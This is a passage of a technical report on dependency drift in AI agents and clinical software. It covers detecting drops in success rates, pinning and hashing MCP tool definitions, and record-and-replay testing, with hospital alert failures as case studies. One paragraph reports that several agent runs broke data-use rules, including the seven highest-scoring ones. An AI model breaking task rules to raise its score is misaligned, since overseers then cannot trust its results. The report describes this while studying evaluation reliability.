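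Measuring an interaction takes many runs because the errors of all four success rates add up. Detecting the 8-point interaction in the table with 80% power would take about 800 independent runs per combination, or 3,200 in total. Pairing by task would reduce that number, but many operators will still only be able to detect large interactions. They also need access to the old model, which the company hosting it may have withdrawn.

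### When the old version no longer exists

The operator of an agent that uses a remote service often can't test the agent against the service's old version. Recorded responses from before the suspected change can partly replace it. Without them, the operator can try to reverse the change. For example, if `get_order` seems to have switched to returning amounts in cents, a small program can divide them by 100 before the agent reads them. The operator then interleaves runs with and without this program. If the success rate recovers only in the runs with the program, the switch to cents probably caused the drop.

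Old test results can also help if they include tasks that don't use the suspected tool. Suppose refund tasks fell from 80% to 70%, while questions about opening hours, which never use `get_order`, fell from 90% to 89%. A worse model or a slow server would probably have affected both groups, so about 9 of the 10 points seem specific to refunds. This reasoning is weaker when the tool's definition has changed, since a new definition can affect every task. A change in the model could also affect refunds more than other questions.

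### Monitoring with probe tasks

An operator can detect unannounced changes by running a fixed set of probe tasks every day, using test accounts so that no real money moves. The tasks should cover every important tool, and their expected answers need updating when the correct answer changes. At 30 runs a day, the operator would need almost five days of results to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from a well-established 80% to 70%.

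Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If nothing changes and the operator tests each day's results at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

If nothing has changed, a daily test at the 0.1% level has only a 3% chance of raising a false alarm over 30 days, but it is less sensitive than a test with a more lenient threshold. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, detecting a difference of 2 points on their benchmark takes about 9 complete runs per agent at the 5% level and 20 at the 0.1% level. Using a lenient threshold for the daily test and confirming each alarm with new runs before acting on it requires fewer runs.

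When an operator compares many tools or groups of tasks at once, *evalci* offers two corrections. Holm's procedure limits the chance of even one false alarm. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of alarms that are false, so it detects more real changes but also produces more false alarms.

The monitoring itself also needs testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method by Kaplan that includes several checks for this. One, a null test, compares two samples from the same unchanged model. If a test at the 5% significance level finds a difference much more than 5% of the time, the test is faulty. Kaplan also used positive controls, which are changes with a known effect. The operator of the refund agent could switch a test copy of `get_order` to cents and see whether the monitoring raises an alarm.

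The absence of an alarm does not prove that nothing has changed. If each version succeeds in 80% of 290 independent runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 6.5 percentage points in each direction. In Kaplan's method, the operator therefore sets equivalence bounds in advance. For instance, an operator who accepts a loss of up to 3 points would treat the versions as equivalent only if the whole confidence interval lies within that limit.

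### Rare but serious failures

Some failures are too rare to noticeably change an average. Suppose an update makes the refund agent pay €180 instead of €1.80 in one run out of 1,000. The success rate falls by at most 0.1 points, and there is a 75% chance that 290 test runs contain no such payment. If an operator sees no serious failure in 290 runs, the true rate of serious failures could still be about 1%.

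The runs with the highest scores may be the ones that went wrong. In the main experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on data use, including the seven with the highest scores. Excluding the ten runs lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 but barely changed the spread between the averages. The researchers found the violations by inspecting the code the agents delivered.

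An average success rate also doesn't show how consistently an agent solves the same task, which matters for tasks it repeats daily. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. With one of the programs, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems on average, but only 15.5% in all five attempts.

For serious failures, checking every real run is usually better than waiting for a test to catch one. The shop could compare each refund with the amount the customer originally paid, using its own payment records rather than `get_order`. A single refund of €180 for a €1.80 order would then be enough to raise an alarm.

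## Can an agent's tools be frozen, recorded and tested before an update?

An operator can test an update before it reaches customers only if the old version keeps running in the meantime. Pinning makes this possible for some tools by holding a dependency at one exact version and refusing or flagging any other. How much pinning holds constant depends on who runs the tool.

### Pinning in four cases

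If an MCP server is a local package, the operator can choose the exact version to install, but setup instructions often leave the version out. For example, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code includes the launch command `npx -y @example/mcp-server`, which can install a newer release without anyone deciding to update. Even a command that names a version can install newer dependencies. A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, is stricter because in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), a paper on signed MCP packages, identifies a release by a single hash covering its manifest, code and dependencies. A matching hash and a valid signature prove where the package came from, but not what it does with the data it receives.

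A container packages the server with its libraries and system software. The publisher can move a label such as "latest" to a new container image, so the operator should refer to the image by its hash. This pins everything inside the container, but most official MCP servers rely on an outside service. Even in a pinned container, `get_order` would start returning cents as soon as the order company's service did.

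A client can detect changes to a tool definition by storing its hash when someone approves the tool and comparing it with the hash of each definition received later. The library described in ai-tool-guard's *MCP Drift Detection* does this for a tool's name and schema. It sorts the schema's fields first, so a different order doesn't raise an alarm, and it also flags tools that have no stored hash. But the hash leaves out the description, so the library misses changes to its wording. It also seems to miss withdrawn tools, because it only looks up stored hashes for current tools. Before its developers removed the feature, the security scanner mcp-scan compared only descriptions, so it gave no warning when a tool gained an argument. An operator has to hash the complete definition to catch changes to both the description and the schema.

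Comparing tool lists at each connection can still miss a change, because a server may replace its tools mid-session. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), a change notice immediately invalidates the client's stored list. The client therefore needs to repeat the comparison every time it fetches the list. The pages of a long list may come from different versions, so a client that needs a consistent list should refetch them all from the beginning.

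A client can pin a remote service's interface but not the behavior behind it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, showed this with a hosted model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model wrote a call without a recipient because the tool's definition gave a safe default recipient. While the call waited for permission, the server switched to a version with a different default and announced the change. In all 12 such trials, the call went to the new recipient. Some suppliers let clients request a particular version, but the client still has to trust the supplier not to change it.

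### The cost of staying on one version

A pinned version misses security fixes. Kim and Kang compared two releases of the reference MCP server for Git, a version control program, with the same relevant tool definitions. The older release treated an argument as a Git option and created a file, while the newer one rejected the call. Version 0.22.2 of the database server DBHub changed a database in read-only mode, and version 0.22.6 blocked the change. Comparing the tool definitions would not have revealed either fix.

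The supplier may also shut down the pinned version of a remote service. A local package can stop working if the service behind it drops the interface that the package uses. Someone therefore has to watch for security notices and shutdown dates, though few suppliers of MCP servers publish shutdown dates.

Strict pinning also blocks harmless calls. When a call to create a repository doesn't specify whether it should be private, version 1.4 of GitHub's MCP server makes it private and version 1.3 makes it public. Kim and Kang tested six pending calls after a version change that would have made the repository public in three cases and left it private in the other three. Pinning to the exact release stopped all six, and approving the other release as a whole let all six through. Their method, which checks what each call would do under the other version, let through only the three safe ones. However,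 it needs a reviewed analysis of the server's source code, which an operator can't normally get for a commercial remote service.

Comparing definitions also takes people's time. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) counted how often different rules would have required a user to approve an existing tool again. The count covered 604 releases of 39 server packages, published between January 2025 and September 2026.

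| Rule for asking again | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Any change in the definition | 2,004 |
| Any change in the input schema | 1,197 |
| The schema may allow something new (SchemaCaps) | 645 |
| Old calls may no longer be valid | 617 |

Of the 2,004 approvals, 807 concerned only a description or title. The SchemaCaps rule catches changes such as one in Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. Version 0.1.35 added an argument that lets the agent choose the command interpreter. Every old call stayed valid, so a compatibility check would have passed the update, even though the agent could now do more than the user had approved.

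SchemaCaps is meant to limit what an agent is allowed to do, not to keep it reliable. It ignores changes to tool descriptions, although these can change which tool an agent picks. It also accepts changes that only make a schema stricter, even if old calls then fail. An operator worried about dependency drift would do better to flag every change and send only the riskier ones to a person. Ameur and colleagues warn that even 645 questions in 21 months may lead users to approve changes without reading them.

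### What agent products do when a definition changes

Ameur and colleagues also examined how eight MCP products responded at the end of September 2026 when a tool's schema began to allow more than before. In their tests, a server removed a restriction from a file-reading tool during a session and added an argument for an outside web address.

| Product | Response to the wider schema | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
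| Official TypeScript and Python libraries | Accept the new definition; a program learns of the change only if its developer wrote code for this | Test and source code |
| Vercel AI SDK | Accepts it by default; an optional check reports any change | Test and source code |
| VS Code | Keeps earlier approvals, which depend on the tool's name | Source code |
| Claude Code | Fetches the new list; permission rules depend on the tool's name | Documentation |
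| Claude Desktop and Cursor | Not documented | Documentation |
| mcp-scan 0.4.2 | Gives no warning if the description is unchanged | Test and source code |

None of the six products whose behavior could be determined asked the user to approve a tool again after it was rewritten. A product that identifies tools by name treats a rewritten tool as the one the user approved.

Many programs don't ask users to approve ordinary tool calls, so there is no approval to renew when a tool changes. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined 41 open-source programs and developer kits that connect to MCP servers. In a default setup, 32 run ordinary tool calls without asking the user, and seven, including VS Code and Gemini CLI, ask first. An approval prompt gives the user a chance to notice a strange argument, but it is unlikely to reveal that one of the tool's defaults has changed.

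According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code fetches a server's tool list again when the server sends notice of a change. If the fetch fails, Claude Code keeps the old tools until a later attempt succeeds. Servers that use the newest version of the protocol send these notices over a connection that Claude Code holds open. If that connection keeps closing, Claude Code may wait about six hours before reopening it and use the old list in the meantime. An agent may therefore accept a new definition without review, or use an outdated one for hours.

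Agent products don't always respond when a server announces a change to its tools. *MCP*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, describes a tool that the server had announced but that stayed unavailable until the session restarted. The user reported the same fault in Claude Code, though its documentation now describes announced tools becoming available without a restart. An operator can test for the fault by changing a tool on a test server and seeing what the agent receives.

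### Recording a run and playing it back

Record and replay lets an operator rerun an agent without contacting the live services. It usually works as follows:

1. During a real run, a program saves every tool call with its arguments and result, and often the model's replies too. It removes passwords and personal data.
2. The operator changes one component, such as the instructions, the model or a tool definition.
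3. The agent receives the original request again. When it calls a tool, the program returns the saved result.
4. The operator compares the new run with the old one.

The main difficulty is that a changed agent may ask for something that nobody recorded. In the refund example, the recording might contain the order for the kettle but no customer history. If the new version of the agent looks up that history first, the program has no response to return.

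An agent may call different tools from one run to the next even when nothing has changed. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analyzed 2,957 runs of financial agents on invented cases. In one task, agents investigated faulty data and chose whether to repair it, quarantine it or pass it to a person. Claude Sonnet 4 ran each of 50 cases three times. All three runs reached the same decision in 84% of cases, but they used the same set of tools in only 56% and called them in the same order in only 26%. A recording of one run would therefore often lack a response that another run needs.

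Khatchadourian distinguishes two ways of repeating a run. In a live rerun, the agent calls the real tools again, so a difference can come from the agent or from the tools. In a controlled replay, the experimenter supplies a frozen environment or a fixed rule for responses, so the tools can't cause the difference. If an operator uses both and the agent behaves as before in controlled replays but not in live reruns, the tools have probably changed, provided there are enough runs to rule out chance.

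The operator also has to decide what to compare. On a case with a negative trade price, all three of Claude's runs ended with "quarantine", but only one had called the tool that alerts a person. The identical decisions may not have been Claude's, because the software entered "quarantine" whenever it couldn't read a decision, and the records don't show when this happened. In other cases, the runs called the same tools but ended with different decisions. The operator also needs to compare arguments, not just tool names, to catch a refund of 4500 instead of 45.00, since both runs call `issue_refund`.

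The number of runs affects the result as well. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that *k* runs all agree is

$$0.9^k + 0.1^k$$

which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. Khatchadourian ran local models eight times per case and hosted models three times, so the two groups' agreement rates are not directly comparable. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study did not change any tools.

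### When the recording has no answer

The strictest way to replay saved results is exact matching, in which the program returns a result only if the agent calls the same tool with the same arguments, and otherwise stops the run. Exact matching never gives the agent a false answer, but it may stop many runs that would have succeeded. An operator can reduce the number of stops by ignoring differences that don't matter, such as the order of fields, and by combining recordings from several runs.

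A second remedy is to simulate the missing response. An early example is StableToolBench's virtual server, which could use a language model to simulate services that no longer worked. This let almost every run continue. But the simulated response may be wrong, and a simulator that works from an old description will reproduce the old behavior, such as returning the kettle's price in euros after the real service has switched to cents.

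A frozen environment is a working copy of the service with its own data. It can respond to new requests and keep track of what the agent does, so an order shows as refunded after the refund agent issues the refund. The operator has to reset the data before each run. A frozen environment is the most realistic of the three remedies but takes the most work, and copying a remote service usually requires the supplier's help. The copy also goes out of date as the real service changes.

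Another approach avoids unrecorded questions by leaving out the model. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Good to Go*, record an agent's tool calls once and then repeat the same steps on a schedule with current data. In 100 repetitions of one recorded task, the sequence of tools never changed. They argue that after a correct recording, every later run will succeed unless the infrastructure fails, because the model was the only source of randomness. This overlooks changes in the tools, although they acknowledge that the system doesn't check whether a tool's output still means the same thing. If a weather service switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the script would keep logging the new numbers as Celsius.

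### Running new code inside an old run

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) combines replay with live execution. It records each point where an agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. The developer later selects which points to run with new code, and Chronicle replays the others from the record. If an agent issues a wrong refund, for example, the developer could add a limit to the refund tool and run the new code with the amount the agent originally requested. The developer can then reuse the recording as a regression test after every change.

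Chawla and Koul tested this on six small incidents. In one, the refund amount came from the order number. In another, an agent mistook a dollar amount for a number of shares and sold about $190,000 worth instead of the requested amount of about $1,000. In all six, the test failed with the faulty tool and passed with both the repaired tool and a harmless edit, as required. A comparison method that took every response from the record could not distinguish the versions because it never ran the repaired tool.

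They also played back all six recordings 20 times, taking every response from the record, and the runs were identical each time. This confirms that the software works, but it provides little evidence about real agents, because the incidents used simulated models that always gave the same output.

Six incidents are also too few to estimate how often the method would work elsewhere. Six successes in a random sample would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 61%, since at that rate all six would succeed about 5% of the time (0.61<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.05). These incidents were not a random sample, because Chawla and Koul wrote them together with the repairs and the tests. Each incident had only three steps, without loops or retries.

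The researchers also made 192 small changes to the code of the repaired tools. Chronicle's tests detected 51 of them, and the comparison method detected none. Another 31 affected only details that the tests ignored, such as a status label. The remaining 110 had no effect on the recorded input, so no test based on these recordings could have found them. For example, if an update breaks the limit for refunds above €200, a recording of the €45 kettle refund won't reveal it.

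Chronicle returns the first recorded response to a tool's first call, the second to its second, and so on, and stops if the number of calls differs. The paper describes no check of the arguments, so a changed agent that asked about a different, unrecorded order might receive the record for the kettle. Chronicle also can't yet reproduce an error that a recorded tool raised, so it is of little use for testing how an agent copes with a withdrawn tool.

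### A procedure for updates

For the refund agent, an operator could combine these methods into five steps. The first is to compare the complete new tool definitions with the approved ones. This takes little work and shows which tools need closer testing.

The second step is to run contract tests, which send fixed calls to the new version and check what comes back. To catch a switch from euros to cents, a test has to compare the result with a known correct value. The operator could keep a test order for which the customer paid €45.00 and require `get_order` to return exactly that value. Another test could request a refund in a test account and then check whether the payment is waiting for approval or has already gone out. Sending a deliberately wrong value is also useful, since many services accept one without returning an error. If the supplier has no test account, the operator can safely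 test only calls that read data.

Third, the operator replays old runs with the new definitions and a live model, repeating each run several times. The tool results still come from the record, so a change in behavior must come from the definitions, the model or chance. This works well for testing reworded descriptions and added tools, but it cannot reveal a change in the live service, because the agent never contacts it. If the tool is a local package, the operator can also run its new version with the recorded arguments and compare the results.

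The fourth step is to give the new version a small share of real traffic. If the shop handles 1,000 refunds a day and sends 5% of them through the new version, a fault affects at most 50 refunds a day instead of 1,000. But small effects take longer to detect. The shop also needs to check payments against its own records, or the trial may miss a wrong amount.

| What moves | Comparing definitions | Contract tests | Replay with new definitions | Small share of traffic |
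|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Yes, except for outages | Yes | Shows how the agent manages without the tool | Yes |
| Structure of the schema | Yes, but for results only if the definition describes them | Yes | Shows whether the agent's calls fit | Yes |
| Wording of the description | Yes | No | Yes | If the effect is large |
| Meaning of a value | Only if the supplier edits the definition | Yes, if the test knows the right value | No | With an independent check |
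| Returned content | No | Only for the records tested | No | If results shift noticeably |
| Side effects | Only if the supplier edits the definition | Yes, if the test checks the outcome | No | With an independent check |

During the trial, each run must use a single version. Kim and Kang set up two copies each of the old and new versions of GitHub's server behind one address that distributed calls at random. Whenever the model had received the new definition but its call reached an old copy, the call requested a public repository instead of a private one. Keeping each session on one version solved the problem. Usually, only the supplier of a remote service can divide traffic this way. If the supplier replaces the old version for everyone at once, the operator cannot run a trial.

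The last step is to save the old package or container image, the old definitions and the agent's old settings so the operator can undo the update. Going back can also change what a call does. In another of Kim and Kang's tests, the model wrote its calls for version 1.4 of GitHub's server, and the operator returned to version 1.3 while the calls were waiting. Every waiting call then requested a public repository. An operator should finish or cancel waiting calls before switching versions in either direction. It also helps if the agent states important values instead of relying on defaults. When the call explicitly requested a private repository, both versions treated it that way.

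## What happens to clinical AI when hospital software changes?

Hospitals dealt with dependency drift long before language-model agents existed. Many use clinical decision support, software that reads a patient's electronic record and gives staff an alert, a reminder or a risk score. Some tools follow fixed rules, and others use a model trained on past patients. A hospital can leave these rules and models untouched for years while other teams and companies keep changing the software that supplies their input.

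### From patient record to model input

When a doctor prescribes a drug, the record stores a code from the hospital's drug dictionary. A rule often finds the drug through a value set, a list of codes that count as, say, beta-blockers. A laboratory result arrives through an interface between two systems as a number with a test code and a unit. A field mapping determines which of a model's inputs receives that number. In a scanner, software turns the raw signal into an image before it reaches any model.

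Different people maintain these steps. In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues analyzed 68 faults from 14 sites in the United States and found that the pharmacy often controls the drug codes and the laboratory controls the test codes. A change to either set of codes can break a rule that nobody has edited. Suppose a rule recommends a blood test for patients who take a certain drug. If the pharmacy changes the drug's code, the rule no longer finds these patients and the alert stops. If the laboratory changes the test's code, the rule no longer finds the results, so it may keep recommending a test that the patient has already had.

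A laboratory result can also change its meaning while its name and unit stay correct. Li and Plebani (2026) explain in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* that a result depends partly on the measurement method, the instrument and the batch of chemicals. A model trained on results from one method may therefore do worse on results from another. They recommend reassessing a model's performance whenever someone changes an input mapping, even if the model stays the same. Their article is a viewpoint and doesn't test how much such changes matter.

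Many alert faults are unrelated to drift. The most common causes among the 68 cases were mistakes in designing or building the rule, followed by new codes that nobody had added to it. Most of the cases came from interviews, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

### Alerts that stopped without an error

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, can disturb the thyroid. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had an alert that recommended a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had a test in the past year. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) reports that the alert failed because the record system's code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099 in November 2009, but the alert's rule still checked for 40.

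The alert kept firing at first because patients who already took amiodarone still had the old code. New patients would not have triggered it for a year anyway. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as some patients stopped taking the drug and others started under the new code. The fault lasted until February 2013. The researchers fitted a trend to the periods when the alert worked, allowing for weekends, and estimated that it should have fired 33,293 times during the fault. It fired 23,519 times, so 9,774 alerts (29%) were missing. The number of patients without a reminder was probably smaller, since one patient can trigger the same alert several times.

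A new product can have a similar effect. One medical center had an alert for patients taking carbamazepine, a drug whose blood level needs checking. When a new brand came onto the market, the pharmacy could supply it, but nobody added it to the rule, so patients on that brand triggered no alert. Another organization avoided this problem by listing ingredients instead of products, but its rule then included products used for other purposes. The rule suggested treatment to smokers who were not already taking a drug to help them quit, such as varenicline. In 2021, US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The rule automatically counted the spray as a drug for quitting, so the alert stopped for smokers who used it.

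*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes the varenicline case and eight others. Most of the others are design faults rather than drift. For example, some rules counted glaucoma eye drops as treatment for heart disease because nobody had limited the rules to drugs that act on the whole body.

At Oregon Health and Science University, an alert was meant to get doctors to use a standard set of orders for enoxaparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. It responded only to a dummy drug record that doctors found when they searched for enoxaparin. During routine maintenance, the pharmacy created a new drug list that replaced the dummy with the real record. Alerts fell from 60–100 a month to fewer than 10, and the few that remained came from doctors who had saved the dummy record in their own lists. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues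 (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, date the new list to July 2015 but the fall in alerts to May, so the exact sequence is unclear. Another alert at the same hospital, for cancer patients with no recorded height, stopped when the record system no longer used the department it applied to. Departments in that system are used mainly for scheduling and billing and change fairly often.

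### Faults that staff could see

The Boston hospital also had an alert that recommended drugs such as aspirin for patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. The alert relied on an outside service to identify these drugs. After someone restarted the service's server, a database fault made the service report that no drugs belonged to the relevant classes. The alert then fired for every patient with the disease, about 94,000 times in 19 days instead of the expected 25,000.

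The empty answer made this rule fire too often because the rule looked for patients who were not on a drug. A rule that looked for patients who were on the drug, like the one for amiodarone, would have stopped firing.

In a third Boston case, programmers tidied up some code during an upgrade the hospital considered low-risk. The change was not supposed to affect the reminders, but the system produced 1.24 million alerts instead of about 381,000, including a mammogram recommendation for a healthy two-month-old boy.

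Software upgrades can also affect devices. At Parkview Health, a group of 11 hospitals, the record system sends each order to an infusion pump and fills in the rate, which a nurse then checks and accepts. Staff reported that the rate field was suddenly staying empty. Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat (2023) report in *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* that questions about recent upgrades to the pharmacy and record systems were at first dismissed. The pump data then showed 80 to 90 failures in the previous two months and more than 900 in the first two weeks of the current month, a daily rate at least 20 times as high. An investigation confirmed that the upgrades had caused the failures.

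Each pump also stores its own drug library, and an update typically reaches 75% of the pumps within 72 hours. The hospitals use several versions at once until the rest receive it.

### New imaging software can help one model and harm another

Researchers often measure a medical model's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without it. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

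Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, studied models that use ultrasound measurements of stiffness to tell malignant breast lesions from benign ones. They trained four models on data from 1,288 patients at several centers, all measured with the original software. They then tested the models on data from 385 patients at one center, where a doctor had measured each lesion with both the original and updated versions.

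| Model | AUC, original software | AUC, updated software |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| XGBoost (many combined decision trees) | 0.872 | 0.934 |
| MARS (another regression method) | 0.894 | 0.847 |

The researchers left the fourth model, a support vector machine, out of the comparison because its probabilities did not match how often the lesions were malignant.

The updated software covers a wider range of stiffness and separates benign from malignant lesions better, which may explain the two improvements. Its readings were also closer to the training data. The first measurement averaged 4.02 meters per second in the training group. In the test group, it averaged 2.95 with the original software and 4.80 with the updated software. The evidence for the MARS model's decline (*p* = 0.045) is weaker than the evidence for the two improvements (*p* < 0.001 for each). Still,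 the same update had opposite effects on models trained on the same data, so a hospital would have to test each model separately.

A better AUC doesn't guarantee better decisions. AUC measures only how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, while a clinic usually acts on scores above a fixed threshold. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but more patients, both sick and healthy, exceed the threshold. The model's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) rises, and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it doesn't flag) falls.

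Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) simulated such an update for breast cancer screening in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*. They set the threshold so that sensitivity and specificity were equal, then made the images sharper, as a scanner manufacturer might. The balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted suddenly and substantially.

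Their remedy adjusts the scores without anyone having to know which patients have cancer. It replaces each new score *s* with

$$s' = F_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\left(F_{\text{new}}(s)\right)$$

Here *F*<sub>new</sub>(*s*) is the share of recent scores at or below *s*, and the inverse of *F*<sub>ref</sub> gives the score that had the same rank before the update. For example, a score higher than 90% of recent scores becomes the score that was higher than 90% of the old ones. In the simulation, this quickly restored the balance. In tests with real images from different scanners, about 250 patients were enough to make the adjustment.

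However, the method assumes the patients are similar before and after the update. If a clinic starts to see more patients with cancer, the adjustment would lower their scores to fit the old distribution. Some of the researchers also worked for Kheiron Medical Technologies, an AI company.

### Sepsis models after a change of diagnosis codes

In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues at MIT and the news outlet STAT examined models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They imitated two commercial products, from Epic and Dascena, using the companies' published lists of inputs. Epic's has more than 40 inputs, including diagnoses and laboratory results, while Dascena's uses six vital signs and the patient's age. The researchers trained the models on data from intensive care patients at one Boston hospital from 2008 to 2010, then tested them on later patients.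 The table shows the AUC.

| Inputs and type of model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic list, recurrent neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic list without diagnosis codes, recurrent neural network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic list, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic list without diagnosis codes, logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
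| Dascena list, recurrent neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Dascena list, logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

By the last period, the neural network with Epic's inputs was barely better than guessing. In October 2015, the hospital had switched its international diagnosis codes from ICD-9 to the newer ICD-10. The models had learned only the old codes and could not use the new ones. Without diagnosis codes, the network's performance fell by 0.045 instead of 0.204, so the switch probably explains more than three quarters of the original drop.

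Logistic regression lost 0.080 with the codes and 0.082 without them, so the switch doesn't explain its decline. Yang and colleagues call the switch a major cause of decline in the models with Epic's inputs, but their figures support this only for the neural network.

They also write that the codes did not make the models more accurate overall. When they trained and tested on patients from all years, this was true of the network (0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without), but logistic regression fell from 0.724 to 0.669 when the codes were removed. Removing an input because it might change can therefore reduce accuracy while that input is still stable.

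Some of the remaining loss may come from changes in medical practice. The study's definition of sepsis depends partly on when staff order antibiotics and take lab samples. In later years, staff took fewer samples during a patient's first ten hours in intensive care, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours. The outcome the models had to predict had therefore changed along with their inputs. Clinicians suggested that the hospital's new partnerships and acquisitions had also brought in different patients, but the study did not measure how much of the loss this caused.

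These results don't show how well the commercial products worked, because the researchers could not copy them exactly. They also never retrained their own models, though a hospital or supplier might retrain theirs.

### How hospitals found the faults

| Fault | Effect | How people found it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code for amiodarone | Missing alerts | By chance, during a demonstration | More than three years |
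| Accidental edit to a rule on lead tests | No alerts | Graphs of alert counts | 850 days |
| New pharmacy list for enoxaparin | Almost no alerts | Graphs of alert counts | Not reported |
| Nasal spray added to the varenicline list | Missing alerts | A Facebook advertisement for the spray | Not reported |
| Outside drug service returned empty classes | Too many alerts | Complaints from staff | 19 days |
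| Upgrade of the Boston record system | Too many alerts | Complaints from staff | A few days |
| Upgrades that affected infusion pumps | Empty rate field | Reports from staff, then pump data | At least two weeks |

Staff quickly notice an absurd alert or an empty field, but they have little reason to notice an alert that never appears. In a 2016 survey of 29 chief medical information officers, 27 had experienced at least one fault in their alerts. User reports revealed faults at 24 sites, ongoing testing at nine, and reviews of performance reports at six. The sample was not representative, and the officers could report only the faults they knew about.

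Staff comments can help hospitals correct alerts that fire wrongly. One alert recommended blood tests for patients who used cyclosporine, which needs monitoring when taken after an organ transplant but not when used as eye drops. Staff who dismissed the alert wrote comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!", and the hospital corrected the rule.

Someone has to check how often alerts fire to notice that one has stopped. After the amiodarone case, the Boston team graphed all 201 active alerts and saw that one for lead tests in two-year-olds had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Someone had apparently blocked the rule by mistakenly adding two unfinished conditions, one on gender and one on smoking. The manual change log had no entry for the edit and the automatic log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find the cause.

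Kassakian and colleagues tested whether control charts could replace some of this visual work. For an alert with an average of *c* firings a month, such a chart usually sets limits at

$$c \pm 3\sqrt{c}$$

so an alert that normally fires 100 times a month would be flagged below 70 or above 130. The charts also flagged smaller but lasting shifts, such as eight months in a row on the same side of the average.

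An expert had looked at graphs of 226 alerts over five years and marked 21 as suspicious. The charts were usable for 19 of these and flagged 18, but they also flagged 44 alerts that the expert considered normal. Only four of the expert's 21 turned out to be faults, none of which users or analysts had noticed before. Eight were expected changes, and the researchers could not explain the other nine.

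In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025), Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues screened about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic for those that staff dismissed most often and those whose frequency had at least doubled or halved. A panel of more than thirty specialists reviewed the results, and separate technical and clinical groups investigated an alert that the panel could not explain.

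That alert warned staff when a patient's isolation did not fit the patient's infection, and the number of warnings rose sharply in April 2023. The technical group found no faulty logic or software change. The clinical group found several causes, including the end of universal masking at about the same time. A sudden change in alerts is therefore worth investigating but does not prove that software has changed. The method also starts with alerts that staff dismiss in large numbers, so it would probably miss an alert that stopped firing long ago.

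Learned models can raise similar false suspicions. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that identifies patients at risk of suicidal behavior. At first, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one who would have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide within 30 days. In February 2021, this number jumped to 136 after the hospital began applying the model to a much broader group of patients. Among the original group, it was only 22.

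Checking a model's inputs can reveal a software change before enough patients' outcomes are known. Li and Plebani recommend watching for missing values, shifts in the incoming data, excessive alerts and frequent overrides. After the Boston cases, Wright and colleagues also recommended monitoring outside services, retesting existing rules after every major upgrade, and using tools that show which rules depend on a code before anyone changes it.

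### What carries over to language-model agents

None of these studies tested a language-model agent, so their figures don't predict how often agents would fail. But an agent in a hospital would depend on the same codes, interfaces and services, and the people who maintain them might not know which tools the agent uses.

The main difference is that the older tools read fixed fields, while an agent can read text and choose its own queries. An agent that sees "amiodarone" in a medication list doesn't need to know whether the drug's code is 40 or 7099. But it could still suggest help with quitting smoking after reading that a varenicline prescription is a nasal spray for dry eyes.

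This advantage disappears when a tool hides the code. Suppose an agent asks a tool for all patients who take amiodarone, and the tool searches for code 40. The agent would receive a plausible list containing only patients who started the drug before the change, and nothing in the list would show that anyone was missing. The agent could check individual records, but it would need a reason to.

An agent that reads free text can also be affected by changes that wouldn't affect a fixed rule that reads only coded fields. For example, if a hospital changes its template for doctors' notes to list old medications above current ones, the agent might treat an old prescription as current.

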